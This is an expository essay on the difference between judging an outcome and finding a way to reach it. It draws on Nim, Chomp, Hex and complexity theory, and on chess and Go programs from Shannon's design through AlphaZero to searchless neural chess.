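# Knowing which outcome one wants and knowing how to reach it, in people and in designed agents

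## Judging an outcome and finding a way to it

Knowing which outcome one wants and knowing how to bring it about are separate abilities, and an agent can have the first with very little of the second. A beginner at chess learns within minutes to recognise checkmate, in which an enemy piece attacks the king and no legal move ends the attack. Given a position where a quiet rook move starts a forced mate, the same beginner can want that mate and be able to recognise it when it happens, but have no idea which piece to move.

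In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks how anyone can look for something unknown, and how they would recognise it if they found it. Newell and Simon (1976), in their ACM Turing Award lecture, gave an answer from early artificial intelligence research. They argued that stating a problem means specifying a test that solutions must pass and a generator that produces candidates. Someone has a problem when they know the test but their generator does not immediately produce anything that passes it. They used chess as an example, where the test for checkmate is simple and any player can list the legal moves, but nobody has a procedure that lists only winning moves.

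Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, had drawn the same distinction between describing what a thing is and describing how to make it. A circle can be described as all points equidistant from a given point, or as what one gets by fixing one arm of a compass and rotating the other. Simon compared the two kinds of description to a blueprint and a recipe, and took problem solving to be the work of finding a recipe for a given blueprint. This resolves Meno's puzzle, because going from recipe to blueprint is the easy direction, requiring one only to carry out the steps and look at the result.

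The gap between judging an outcome and finding a way to it appears in solved and unsolved games, chess and Go programs, human players, everyday goals, attempts to infer goals from imperfect play, theoretical agents with limited computation, agents that search against an imperfect evaluator, and language models that generate and check answers. In each case, we can ask which kind of evaluation is easy, what makes the search hard, and what this implies for designing an agent that can score outcomes with little computation but can only search approximately.

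### Three senses of "evaluation"

Chess players use the word "evaluate" for at least three different things, and much confusion about the gap comes from sliding between them.

Outcome evaluation means scoring a finished result. In chess, the rules determine whether a game is won, drawn or lost, and it is easy to tell which.

Position value is the outcome that best play would produce from an unfinished situation. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, explained why every chess position has one. Chess has no dice or hidden cards, and its rules bring every game to an end, so in any position either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. In principle, one can find out which by listing every possible continuation to its end and working backward. Shannon imagined two players of unlimited intellect who would survey the pieces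 and immediately either agree to a draw or have one of them resign. Other players know from this argument only that the value exists. More than seventy-five years later, chess remains unsolved, as the Hindustan Times noted in *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026). The great majority of games between the best programs end in draws, which suggests but does not prove that the starting position is a draw.

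Heuristic evaluation is a quick, approximate estimate of a position value. The familiar one counts pieces: about nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight, one for a pawn. Shannon sketched a formula that added small corrections for weak pawns and for the number of available moves, and warned that such principles have only statistical validity. (What chess programs later did with such formulas is a story of its own.)

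The three can differ for the same position. Suppose White has just captured a queen, and Black can now recapture with checkmate. Outcome evaluation does not yet apply because the game is still going. The position value is a loss for White, even though White is a queen ahead in the piece count.

A heuristic evaluation is also useful because it can rank winning positions, which an exact value cannot. The exact value of a position is only a win, a draw or a loss, and to a perfect player the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate next move. But a fallible player is much better off a queen ahead than a pawn ahead, even if both positions are theoretically won. For this reason, Shannon thought it quite proper for the approximate scale to be more or less continuous.

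### Why exact position values are as hard to get as good moves

A chess player who knew the exact value of every position could always find a best move. "Programming a Computer for Playing Chess", Shannon's paper, explains why: the player could compare the positions that each legal move leads to and choose the move with the best result. So if "good" means the exact position value, it is wrong to say that beginners can tell good positions from bad ones but can't find the moves.

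Suppose an agent had a function f(P) that returned +1 for every position won for the agent, 0 for every drawn one and −1 for every lost one. It could then play perfectly by one-step lookahead, applying f to the position after each legal move and playing a move with the highest score. This works because, on the agent's turn, a position has the same value as the best position the agent can move to. For example, it is won exactly when at least one move leads to a won position. The agent's move therefore keeps the value the same, and the opponent's move either keeps it the same or, if it is a mistake, raises it. When the game ends, the value is the result.

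A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so choosing one would take about 30 uses of f. Anyone who could compute exact position values efficiently could therefore play perfect chess efficiently. Conversely, anyone with access to a perfect player could learn the value of any position by having that player play both sides and noting the result. Exact position values cannot, in general, be much easier to obtain than good moves.

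Some games are exceptions. Nim has a simple formula for f, and for some other games a proof shows who wins from the starting position without identifying a winning move. But such a proof gives only the starting position's value, while one-step lookahead needs the value of every position the next move could produce.

For a small part of chess, f exists as a table. *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* describes Lichess's online access to tables for endings with up to seven pieces, which give an objective evaluation of every move. Lichess has since discussed a partial table for eight pieces, with an example in which a heuristic conflicts with the position's value. In a 2000 game, Peter Leko and Alexander Beliavsky reached a type of ending that experts normally expect to be drawn because Black has a bishop of the right colour, but White could have won from that particular position. A lookup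 can now settle such questions only because someone has already done the search and stored the answers.

The tables also show a complication in the one-step argument. With king and rook against a lone king, many moves keep the win, and an agent that knew only that each of them led to a won position might move its rook back and forth until the fifty-move rule made the game a draw. Shannon avoided this by including the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move in the definition of a position, so that a position with too few moves left counts as drawn. The endgame tables instead use a second number, the distance to the next winning capture, pawn move or mate. According to python-chess' documentation, *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*, playing by this number guarantees the win from a won position, because it makes progress while preserving the win.

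So the asymmetry is between scoring finished outcomes, which is often trivial, and planning, which often is not. Judging an unfinished situation exactly is hard, like planning. A rough judgement can take little effort but may be wrong.

### How the number of possibilities grows

An agent that must make N decisions in a row, with K options each time, faces K^N possible sequences. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) starts from this count because it rules out examining every sequence and picking the best. Three options at each of four steps make 81 sequences, and ten options at each of ten steps make ten billion. Each further step multiplies the total by K, so with 30 options per step, a computer 30 times as fast can examine every sequence only one step deeper in the same time.

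Shannon estimated how long a machine would take to choose a chess move by checking every variation to the end of the game. A move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a typical game lasts about 40 such pairs, which makes 10^120 variations. He wrote that a machine checking a million variations a second would need over 10^90 years for the first move, though the division gives about 10^106. Storing the right move for every position would be no more practical, since he estimated that there are about 10^43 positions.

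Planning is harder against an opponent, because a single sequence of moves is no longer a plan. White cannot choose Black's replies, so a winning plan needs an answer to each of them, and to each reply after that. Even a correct first move can therefore be hard to recognise. Newell and Simon remarked in passing that chess programs search to test moves and hardly at all to produce them, since producing the 30 candidates takes no effort. It is easy to test whether a final position is a win, but judging a proposed move is not easy unless somebody follows its consequences to the end.

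K^N is the number of possible sequences, but a solver need not try them all. One could solve AX + B = CX + D by trying numbers for X until the two sides matched, but someone who knows algebra subtracts CX and B from both sides, then divides by A − C. Each step has only one sensible choice, so K is in effect 1 and the search never branches. Newell and Simon also considered the opposite case, in which solutions are scattered at random among the candidates and no searcher can do better than any other except by luck. They concluded that search can be intelligent only where the possibilities have some pattern and the searcher can detect it.

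### The lock that clicks

A combination lock shows how hard it can be to reach an easily recognized outcome without a detectable pattern to guide the search. On a lock with four dials, each numbered 0 to 9, a person can test a code by pulling the shackle to see whether it opens. But a failed attempt doesn't show whether the code was nearly right or wrong in every digit. A person trying the 10,000 possible codes in turn will need about 5,000 attempts on average and 10,000 at worst.

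Now suppose the lock is worn, and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct digit. The person can set the dials one at a time, which takes at most 40 tries for four dials with ten settings each. The goal and the test for success are the same as before, but the maximum number of tries for N dials with K settings each has dropped from K^N to K times N.

Simon's example is a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Finding the combination by blind search would take about fifty billion billion trials on average, but it takes only about five hundred if each dial clicks when it reaches the correct setting.

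Like a click, a heuristic evaluation gives the searcher feedback on partial progress before the outcome arrives. Real heuristics are less reliable than the clicks on Simon's safe. Suppose each dial on the four-digit lock clicks at its correct digit and at one wrong digit. Turning every dial through all its settings still takes 40 tries, but it now leaves two candidates per dial, and so 2^4 = 16 codes to test by pulling the shackle. The total is 56 tries, which is still manageable. On Simon's safe, the same fault would leave 2^10 = 1,024 combinations to test. The feedback makes the base of the exponential much smaller but doesn't change the exponent. Newell and Simon reported much the same from two decades of search programs, where building selectivity into the generator usually slowed the branching and postponed the explosion but didn't prevent it.

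A dial that clicks only at a wrong digit is a worse fault, because someone who trusts the click will leave that dial there, set the other three correctly, and find the lock still shut. Counting pieces in chess can mislead in the same way. In the middle of an exchange of queens, the side that captured first is briefly a queen ahead, and a count taken then is meaningless. Shannon therefore wanted the formula applied only after the captures had finished. The lock is also easier because its dials are independent and a correct digit stays correct, whereas a well-placed knight may stop being well placed as soon as a pawn moves.

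### Goals, policies and planners

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In chess it might give 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and these numbers would describe what both a beginner and a world champion want. A chess program may spend all its time comparing piece counts, but a piece count is not a utility function for a player who wants to win, because such a player will give up a queen for checkmate.

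A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Shannon gave the example "number the legal moves and play the first on the list", which is a complete policy for chess but a terrible one. A planner is the process, good or bad, that turns a goal into a policy. It can work by search, which means generating and comparing possible actions or sequences of actions, or by looking moves up in a table.

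*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) models human planning with a deliberately imperfect planner. The simulated agent makes a partial plan, acts on it, and plans again only when the plan runs out. To extend the plan, it searches forward from its present state. For each state s it might explore next, it adds the cost of getting there, c(s), to a heuristic estimate, h(s, g), of the remaining cost of reaching the goal g. A standard search method called A* always explores the state with the lowest total, but this agent chooses with some randomness, so it sometimes explores a less promising state. It stops searching when it reaches the goal or has used up a fixed budget of states. If the budget runs out first, it acts on a plan that stops short of the goal. Raising the budget or reducing the randomness changes how the agent plans, and usually how it behaves, but not its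 goal.

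## Nim, Hex and Chomp: knowing that a win exists without knowing how to play it

In most games, working out exactly who is winning is about as hard as finding good moves. In Nim, a short calculation gives both the winner and a winning move. In Chomp and Hex, a short proof shows that the first player can win from the starting position, but nobody can name a winning first move except on some small or special boards.

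### Nim, where a formula gives the move

In Nim, two players take turns removing objects from heaps. On each turn, a player must take at least one object from a single heap and may take the whole heap. Whoever takes the last object wins.

A position is losing if the player about to move will lose against best play, and winning otherwise. *Word Subtraction Games* (2026) uses this classification, which is standard for such games and is worked out backward from the end. A player who faces an empty table has already lost, so that position is losing. Any other position is winning if some move from it leads to a losing position, and losing if every move leads to a winning one.

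In Nim with two equal heaps, the player about to move loses, because the opponent can copy each move in the other heap and so take the last object. *A Math Circle in Third Grade* (2026) includes this game in a course for children. The children also played a one-heap game where each move takes one, two or three pebbles, and worked out by playing that a player should always leave the opponent a multiple of four.

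Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 offer nothing to copy. The general rule, which the mathematician Charles Bouton published in 1901, starts by writing each heap in binary, as a sum of fours, twos and ones:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Binary sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row has a 1 under each column that contains an odd number of 1s, and a 0 under the others. Here it reads 010, which is binary for 2. Bouton's rule is that a position is losing for the player to move exactly when this sum is 0, so a winning move leaves the opponent with a sum of 0. Here, that means changing the twos digit of one heap. Changing that digit in the heap of 3 turns 011 into 001, which reduces the heap to 1. This is the only one of the twelve legal moves that wins, because changing the same digit in the other heaps would turn 4 into 6 or 5 into 7, and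 players cannot add objects.

To see why the rule works, suppose first that the sum is 0, so every column has an even number of 1s. Any move changes exactly one heap, and so at least one digit in that heap's row. The column containing that digit now has an odd number of 1s, so the player cannot leave a sum of 0.

If the sum is not 0, at least one heap has a 1 in the leftmost column with an odd number of 1s. The player picks such a heap and changes its digit in every odd column, which makes all the columns even. The leftmost change turns a 1 into a 0, which makes the number smaller whatever happens to the digits on its right, so the move is legal.

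An empty table has a sum of 0. A player who always leaves a sum of 0 will never face the empty table, and since the heaps keep shrinking, the opponent eventually will. After the winning move leaves 1, 4 and 5, the opponent might cut the 5 to 2. The sum of 1, 4 and 2 is 7, or 111 in binary, so the winner changes all three digits of the 4, from 100 to 011, and leaves 1, 3 and 2.

Nim with ten heaps of up to 1,000 objects each has about 10^30 positions. The rule needs only the ten heap sizes to give the exact value of any position and, when that position is winning, a move that keeps it won.

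### Chomp, and how to steal a strategy

David Gale introduced Chomp in 1974. The board is a rectangle of squares, like a bar of chocolate, and the top-left square is poisoned. On each turn a player picks a remaining square and removes it together with every square below it, to its right, or both. The player who has to take the poisoned square loses.

On every board larger than a single square, the first player can win. *Hanf numbers for poset games* (2025) gives a short version of the proof:

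1. The game must end and cannot be drawn, so every position is either winning or losing.
2. Imagine that the first player bites off only the bottom-right corner. If this leaves a losing position, the first player has found a winning move.
3. If it does not, the second player has a winning reply. Say that this reply is a bite at square s.
4. A bite at s would have removed the corner anyway, because the corner lies below and to the right of everything else. The first player could therefore have bitten s at the start and left exactly the same position, with the second player to move.

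Either the corner or s is a winning first move. The argument is called "strategy stealing" because the first player takes over the second player's winning reply. It does not show whether the corner wins or where s is. According to *Combinatorial Game Complexity* (2015), deciding who wins at Chomp is trivial, but finding a winning first move appears quite difficult and has no known fast algorithm.

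On a 3×3 board, for instance, the corner bite loses because the opponent can bite the centre square. The first player should bite the centre first. This leaves an L made of the poisoned square and two arms of equal length. Whenever the opponent shortens one arm, the first player shortens the other to match, until only the poisoned square remains for the opponent. The first player can win the same way on any larger square board by first biting the square diagonally next to the poisoned one.

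On a board with two rows, the first player wins by taking only the corner square diagonally opposite the poisoned one. This leaves the top row one square longer than the bottom row, and the first player can restore that shape after every reply. If the opponent shortens the bottom row to c squares, the first player cuts the top row to c + 1. If the opponent bites into the top row and leaves two equal rows, the first player removes the last square of the bottom row. On a one-row board, the first player takes everything except the poisoned square. *Structural Results for 4 x n Chomp* (Garg, 2026) lists one-row and two-row boards as the cases with a complete solution.

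These strategies are simple because the winner can always return to the same family of shapes. A 3×4 board has no such family. The winning first bite is at the third square of the second row, which leaves rows of 4, 2 and 2. The winning reply is then to take the whole bottom row if the opponent removes the last square of the top row, or to cut the top row to two squares if the opponent removes the last square of the bottom row.

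Gale asked whether the winning first move is always unique. Sheiner (2026), in *Unique Winning Opening Move in Three-Row Chomp*, proved that it is for every board with three rows, using AI tools to explore the problem and the proof assistant Lean to check the proof. On boards with up to 12 columns, the winning bite is in the second row when there are 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 11 columns, and in the third row when there are 2, 5, 7, 9 or 12. A known recurrence produces these two sequences from smaller positions, but no known formula gives the move directly, so a player who knows that there is exactly one winning move may still have to compute a table to find it.

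For four-row Chomp, Garg's program listed all 961,619,972 losing positions whose rows have at most 3,000 squares. It worked like the sieve that finds prime numbers. Each time it found a losing position, it marked as winning every position from which a player could reach that losing position in one bite. The data show some regularities but no general rule for playing.

Larger Chomp boards can have more than one winning first move. Ken Thompson found two on the 8×10 board, and the mathematician Doron Zeilberger later offered a $100 donation for a board with at least three. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026) presents one, the 10×42 board, which has exactly three. Padhi worked with Anthropic's language model Claude, which supplied the mathematical ideas, proofs and code. The program classified some 29 billion positions in under half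 an hour to find the three moves.

A related challenge, which Padhi did not solve, asks for all the winning moves on a 1001×1003 board. The board has over 10^600 positions, so the same method is hopeless. Padhi's theorems narrow the search a little by showing that each row contains at most one winning bite and the first row contains none. At most 1,000 of the roughly one million squares are therefore winning moves, and strategy stealing guarantees that there is at least one.

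A pattern that holds on small Chomp boards can fail on larger ones. Padhi studied shapes with three rows of b squares and, below them, q rows of a single square, and found that for b from 2 to 6 such a shape is losing exactly when q = 2b − 3. At b = 7 the formula gives q = 11, but the correct value is 12. Padhi also identified why these shapes are hard to analyse separately from the rest of the game. A bite into a shape with two different row lengths can leave three lengths, another bite can leave four, and so on, so no small family of shapes contains all the positions that matter.

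### Hex, and the bridges that solve small boards

A Hex board is a rhombus of hexagonal cells, with the same number of cells along each side. The players, Blue and Red, take turns placing a stone of their own colour on an empty cell, and stones never move once placed. Blue wins by joining the two blue sides with an unbroken chain of stones, and Red by joining the two red sides.

The strategy-stealing proof for Hex goes back to John Nash. *A Brief Review of Fixed Points, Hex Game and Hex Theorem* (2025) bases it on the facts that a game of Hex cannot end in a draw and that an extra stone of your own colour never hurts you. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow that strategy as if moving second, which the symmetry of the board allows. If the strategy called for the cell that held the extra stone, the first player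 could place another stone anywhere else. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible. So the second player has no winning strategy, and since there are no draws, the first player must have one.

The first stone in this proof can go anywhere, because the proof only needs it to be harmless, so it doesn't show which openings are good. But on small boards, people have found explicit winning strategies by using a pattern called a bridge. Two blue stones form a bridge if they do not touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If Red takes one of these cells, Blue takes the other and joins the stones. A blue stone near Blue's side of the board can be linked to that side in the same way.

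On a 3×3 board, Blue wins by starting in the centre. The centre cell touches two cells along each blue side, and these two pairs do not overlap. Whenever Red takes one cell of a pair, Blue takes the other. Blue completes a chain whatever order Red plays in, so there is no need to check every possible game.

Larger boards need far more elaborate combinations of patterns. In 2002, Jing Yang, Simon Liao and Mirek Pawlak used such combinations to build an explicit winning strategy for the 7×7 board, and they soon extended the method to central openings on the 8×8 and 9×9 boards. Computer searches later settled the remaining openings on those two boards. *New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune* (Fabiano and Hayward, 2020) reports that all winning first moves are known for boards up to 9×9, and four are known for 10×10. For general board sizes, nobody knows an explicit winning strategy or even one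 winning first move. In July 2026, *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* (Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza, 2026) still described explicit strategies as limited to relatively small boards. It also showed that on a 5×5 board, the first player can guarantee a winning chain of at most seven stones, but not a shorter one.

On an 11×11 Hex board, a standard size for play, we know an explicit winning strategy for Black if Black opens with two stones instead of one. *On 3-terminal positions in Hex* (2025) gives a pair of opening stones from which Black can force a win, and proves it by dividing the board into regions small enough for a solver. With one opening stone, we know that Black can win but not where to put the stone.

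### Ultra-weak, weak and strong solutions

Game researchers distinguish three senses of "solving a game". An ultra-weak solution establishes who wins from the starting position, or that the game is a draw, but need not show how to play. The proof that the first player can win 11×11 Hex is an example.

A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves this result from the starting position against any defence. *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020) describes Hex as weakly solved up to size 10. A 10×10 board has up to 3^100 arrangements of stones, or about 5 × 10^47, which a University of Alberta page on Hex describes as too many to search exhaustively. A weak solution can leave out most of them because it needs only one winning move for each of the winner's turns. It still has to answer every move by the loser, but it can ignore the positions that the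 winner's choices avoid.

A strong solution gives best play from every legal position, including positions that only bad moves could produce. Bouton's rule is a strong solution of Nim, so a player who knows it can take over somebody else's game halfway through and still find the best move. A player with only a weak solution might not know how to continue.

A program can come close to a strong solution of 7×7 Hex by solving positions on request. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) used the solver MoHex this way to test game-playing agents. MoHex reports only whether a position is a win or a loss, so it rates all winning moves as equal. With these exact values, an agent can still win from a winning position by looking one move ahead. It cannot put off the win forever, as it might in a chess ending, because every move in Hex fills a cell and the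 game must end within 49 moves.

### P, NP and EXPTIME

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm always solves it in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Choosing a move in Nim is in P.

The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One example is subset sum, which asks whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a given target. For the list 14, 23, 31, 47, 58 and 66 and the target 120, finding an answer may take some trial and error, but anyone can check that 23 + 31 + 66 = 120.

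A list of 60 numbers has 2^60 subsets, or about a billion billion, but a solver can check whether any of them adds up to a target without trying them all. The solver can split the list in half, compute the roughly one billion sums that each half can make, sort them, and look for a pair, one from each half, that adds up to the target. The work still grows exponentially, but with half the exponent.

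The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP, where answers are easy to check, is also in P, where answers are easy to find. It was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (2026). AI systems had by then settled some related questions. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports on a Claude model's proof, checked in Lean, of an algebraic counterpart to the conjecture that P and NP differ. The proof shows that one formula, the permanent of a matrix, cannot be calculated efficiently using only additions and multiplications.

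Another result made some problems in NP look easier. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each of which can be met in three ways. The exponential time hypothesis held that the work needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 an AI system found a faster algorithm, again with a proof in Lean. Twyman reports in *Another AI Breakthrough* that the complexity theorist Ryan Williams responded by urging colleagues to give more weight to the possibility that P equals NP.

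The difficulty of generalised chess does not depend on the answer to that question. This version is played on an n-by-n board with one king per side, a number of other pieces that grows with the board, and no fifty-move rule. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding whether a given player can win from a given position is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in exponential time, meaning the number of steps is at most 2 raised to a fixed power of the input's length. A problem in the class is complete if every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it.

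Computer scientists have proved that EXPTIME contains problems outside P. If generalised chess were in P, one could solve all of those problems quickly by translating them into chess positions, so generalised chess is not in P. Checkmate, however, is easy to recognise on a board of any size. Judging an unfinished game is therefore provably harder than scoring a finished one, even if P equals NP, and any evaluation function that runs in polynomial time must be wrong about some positions. Playing perfectly can require the same judgement, for example when a player must choose between a certain draw and a position that may or may not be won.

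The evidence is weaker for Hex. As Casco and colleagues note, Stefan Reisch proved that deciding who wins from an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited by a fixed power of the input's length, however long it takes. It contains NP and lies within EXPTIME, but nobody has proved that it is larger than P. Reisch's theorem also covers positions with any arrangement of stones, so a simple strategy for playing from the empty board could still exist.

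Knowing that a win exists does not generally make it easier to find. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (2019) shows that finding the winning move guaranteed by strategy stealing is PSPACE-complete for a general class of games like Chomp.

### Why a winning move may have no short proof

When the answer to a subset sum problem is "yes", the numbers that add up to the target are a short proof. The claim that a chess move wins has no obvious short proof, because a winning plan needs an answer to every possible defence.

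In the 3×4 Chomp example, the opponent has seven possible bites after the winning move, not counting the poisoned square. To confirm that the move wins, one has to find a good answer to each bite and then confirm those answers too. If a chess opponent has 30 replies at each turn and the win takes ten more turns, a full list of variations has 30^10 entries, or about 600 trillion.

Sometimes one rule covers all the replies at once. The equal arms in square Chomp and the bridges in 3×3 Hex give proofs that a person can check in a minute. But there is no known reason why every win should have such a rule. If every winning position in Hex had a proof that could be checked in polynomial time, deciding who wins would be in NP, and NP would equal PSPACE. Most complexity theorists doubt this, though no one has ruled it out. (Whether checking is easier than finding outside NP is a separate dispute,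 taken up in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* and the replies to it.)

### Growing boards and one fixed board

Theorems about n-by-n boards describe what happens as n grows and imply little about any one board. Ordinary 8×8 chess is trivial by the standards of complexity theory, because a program with a finite table of the right move for every position could play perfectly in a fixed number of steps, although the table would be far too large to build.

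The theorem that generalised chess requires exponential time does not show that the 8×8 game is hard. The exponential growth might matter only on much larger boards, or it might come from positions that players never meet, since hardness proofs typically arrange the pieces to imitate a computation. Reisch proved that Hex is PSPACE-complete in general, but researchers have found every winning first move on the 9×9 board and have not found one on the 11×11 board. They could not have predicted from Reisch's theorem where between those sizes their methods would stop working. Similarly, the only way to learn how well a machine can play ordinary chess is to build one and test it.

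## Chess and Go programs: from counting pieces to learned judgement

Chess is too large to search to the end, and nobody has found a formula for it like Bouton's rule for Nim. Most chess programs therefore combine a limited search with a heuristic evaluation of the positions where the search stops. Since 1950, these evaluations have grown from a few hand-written rules into neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers. Some networks now play master-level chess without building a search tree, so we can measure how well a program plays by judgement alone.

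### Shannon's design

Shannon proposed that a program look a fixed number of moves ahead, score each resulting position with a formula, and work backward from the scores to choose a move. The formula was the piece count with small corrections, plus 200 points for the king. Since the other terms cannot add up to 200, losing the king outweighs any gain in material, and the program needs no separate rule for checkmate.

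The working backward is called minimax, because it assumes that White will pick the highest score and Black the lowest. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The lowest scores that Black can reach after White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6. Here are nine scores that fit the example, with higher numbers better for White:

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Lowest score |
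|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +3 | +5 | −7 |
| C | +6 | −2 | −6 | −6 |

White should play A. Move C could lead to +6, the best score in the table, but Black would choose the reply that scores −6. To look further ahead, the program repeats the procedure, taking the lowest score wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

A program can find the same move by computing only six of the nine scores. Suppose it works through the table row by row, from left to right. The first row shows that A guarantees White at least +1. Black's first reply to B scores −7, so B is worth −7 at most, and the program can reject it without evaluating the other two replies. Later programmers developed this shortcut, called an alpha-beta cut. In the last row, the +6 doesn't rule out C, but the −2 shows that C is worse than A, so the program can skip the final reply too.

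The savings depend on the order in which the program tries the moves. With 30 options per turn, three moves by each side lead to 30^6 = 729 million final positions. If the program always tries the best move first, alpha-beta needs to evaluate only 2 × 30^3 − 1 = 53,999 of them. If it always tries the worst move first, it saves nothing. A program that can guess good moves before searching can therefore look about twice as far ahead in the same time.

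Shannon also described a more selective program, which would follow captures and checks until the position settled and ignore moves that looked pointless. Chess programs used versions of these ideas for decades. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined an elaborate hand-tuned evaluation with special chips that could search about 200 million positions a second.

### Does an agent need a substitute for its goal?

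A program like Shannon's tries to win by comparing piece counts. Arguably, any agent, however intelligent, would have to do something similar.

Suppose an agent is told only the rules of chess and that a win is better than a draw and a draw better than a loss. Early in the game, almost none of the sequences of moves it can examine reach a result, so its preferences don't help it choose between moves. By the time it could foresee checkmate, it would already have lost most of its pieces. To play well, it must invent substitute measures that it can compute early, such as a piece count. It would maximise these for most of the game, but disregard them whenever that helped it win.

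Much faster hardware would not remove the problem. A computer that performed 10^30 operations a second, and needed only one per position, could examine every line of ten moves by each side in under a second. Eleven moves would take about five minutes, and twelve would take more than three days. Alpha-beta could at best double these depths, still well short of a typical game.

A program can estimate a position's value without a list of features like Shannon's. Go programmers never found a good formula of that kind, because all the stones are alike and a stone's worth depends on whether its group will survive. From 2006, the best Go programs played many partly random games from a position to the end and averaged the results. This method needs to evaluate only finished games, but the average can differ from the position's actual value because random players miss winning moves and fail to punish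 bad ones.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is close to a direct test of the argument. Its designers gave it the rules and the result of each finished game, but no piece values or examples of human play. By playing against itself, it learned, among other things, a function that estimates the final result from an unfinished position. In a 1,000-game chess match with Stockfish, then the leading conventional program, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It searched about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

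AlphaZero supports the claim that an agent needs some way of scoring positions long before the end of the game. Its score is an estimate of the outcome it is trying to achieve, so the score can mislead it only by being inaccurate. A piece count measures something else and can point to the wrong move even when the count is correct. AlphaZero did not have to come up with the idea of estimating the outcome, because its designers built in the procedure for learning the estimate.

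### How a policy network, a value network and tree search work together

AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero use a single neural network with two outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability. The value output estimates the final result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. People often call these the policy network and the value network, although they share most of their layers.

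The program combines them by Monte Carlo tree search, which adds one position at a time to a tree of possible continuations:

1. Starting from the current position, the program walks down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n). Q is the average of the value estimates found after that move so far, and P is the policy network's probability for it. The search has tried this move n times and all the moves from the position N times in total. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has tried less.
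2. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and runs the network on it once.
3. The program adds the new value estimate to the average for each move along the path, changing the sign wherever the other side is to move.
4. After hundreds or thousands of walks, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

For example, suppose the search has tried the moves from a position 100 times, and c is 1. A quiet move has a policy probability of 0.6, and the search has tried it 80 times with an average value of 0.10. Its score is 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.17. A sacrifice has a policy probability of only 0.05, and the search has tried it four times with an average value of 0.30. Its score is 0.30 + 0.05 × 10/5 = 0.40, so the next walk explores the sacrifice. If those four tries had averaged −0.10, the sacrifice would have scored 0 and the search would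 have chosen the quiet move over it.

The policy network directs the search to a few moves, and the value network lets it stop each line of play long before the end of the game. Training then uses the search results to improve both networks. The policy network learns to match how often the search tried each move, and the value network learns to predict who won. The next search starts from better estimates and produces better moves to learn from. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and beat an earlier version of AlphaGo that had beaten a champion by 100 games to 0, according to Google DeepMind (2017).

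*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 after 40 days of training, on a scale where a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. When the same program played without search, choosing the move its policy network rated most probable, it had a rating of 3,055. This was slightly below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which had used search to beat the European champion in 2015. Search therefore added 2,130 points to the rating AlphaGo Zero achieved with the learned judgement from one pass through its network.

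Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, made a similar comparison for chess. They tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, and obtained these ratings:

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network with one-step lookahead | Both, with 400 steps of tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
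| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Both programs played better when they evaluated the position after each legal move and chose the move that led to the highest-rated position than when they rated the moves directly. Evaluating all those positions also took more computation.

### Chess without a search tree

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind mainly wanted to find out how much of a search program's skill a network could learn to reproduce without searching. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning from each position and after each legal move, taking 50 milliseconds over each estimate. This produced scores for about 530 million positions and 15.3 billion moves, and would have taken a single processor 8,864 days.

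The researchers then compared three things a network could learn to predict. The first was an action value, the score of a move in a given position, and the program played the move with the highest predicted score. The second was a state value, the score of a position, and the program looked one move ahead to find the move that left its opponent worst off. The third was the move Stockfish would choose.

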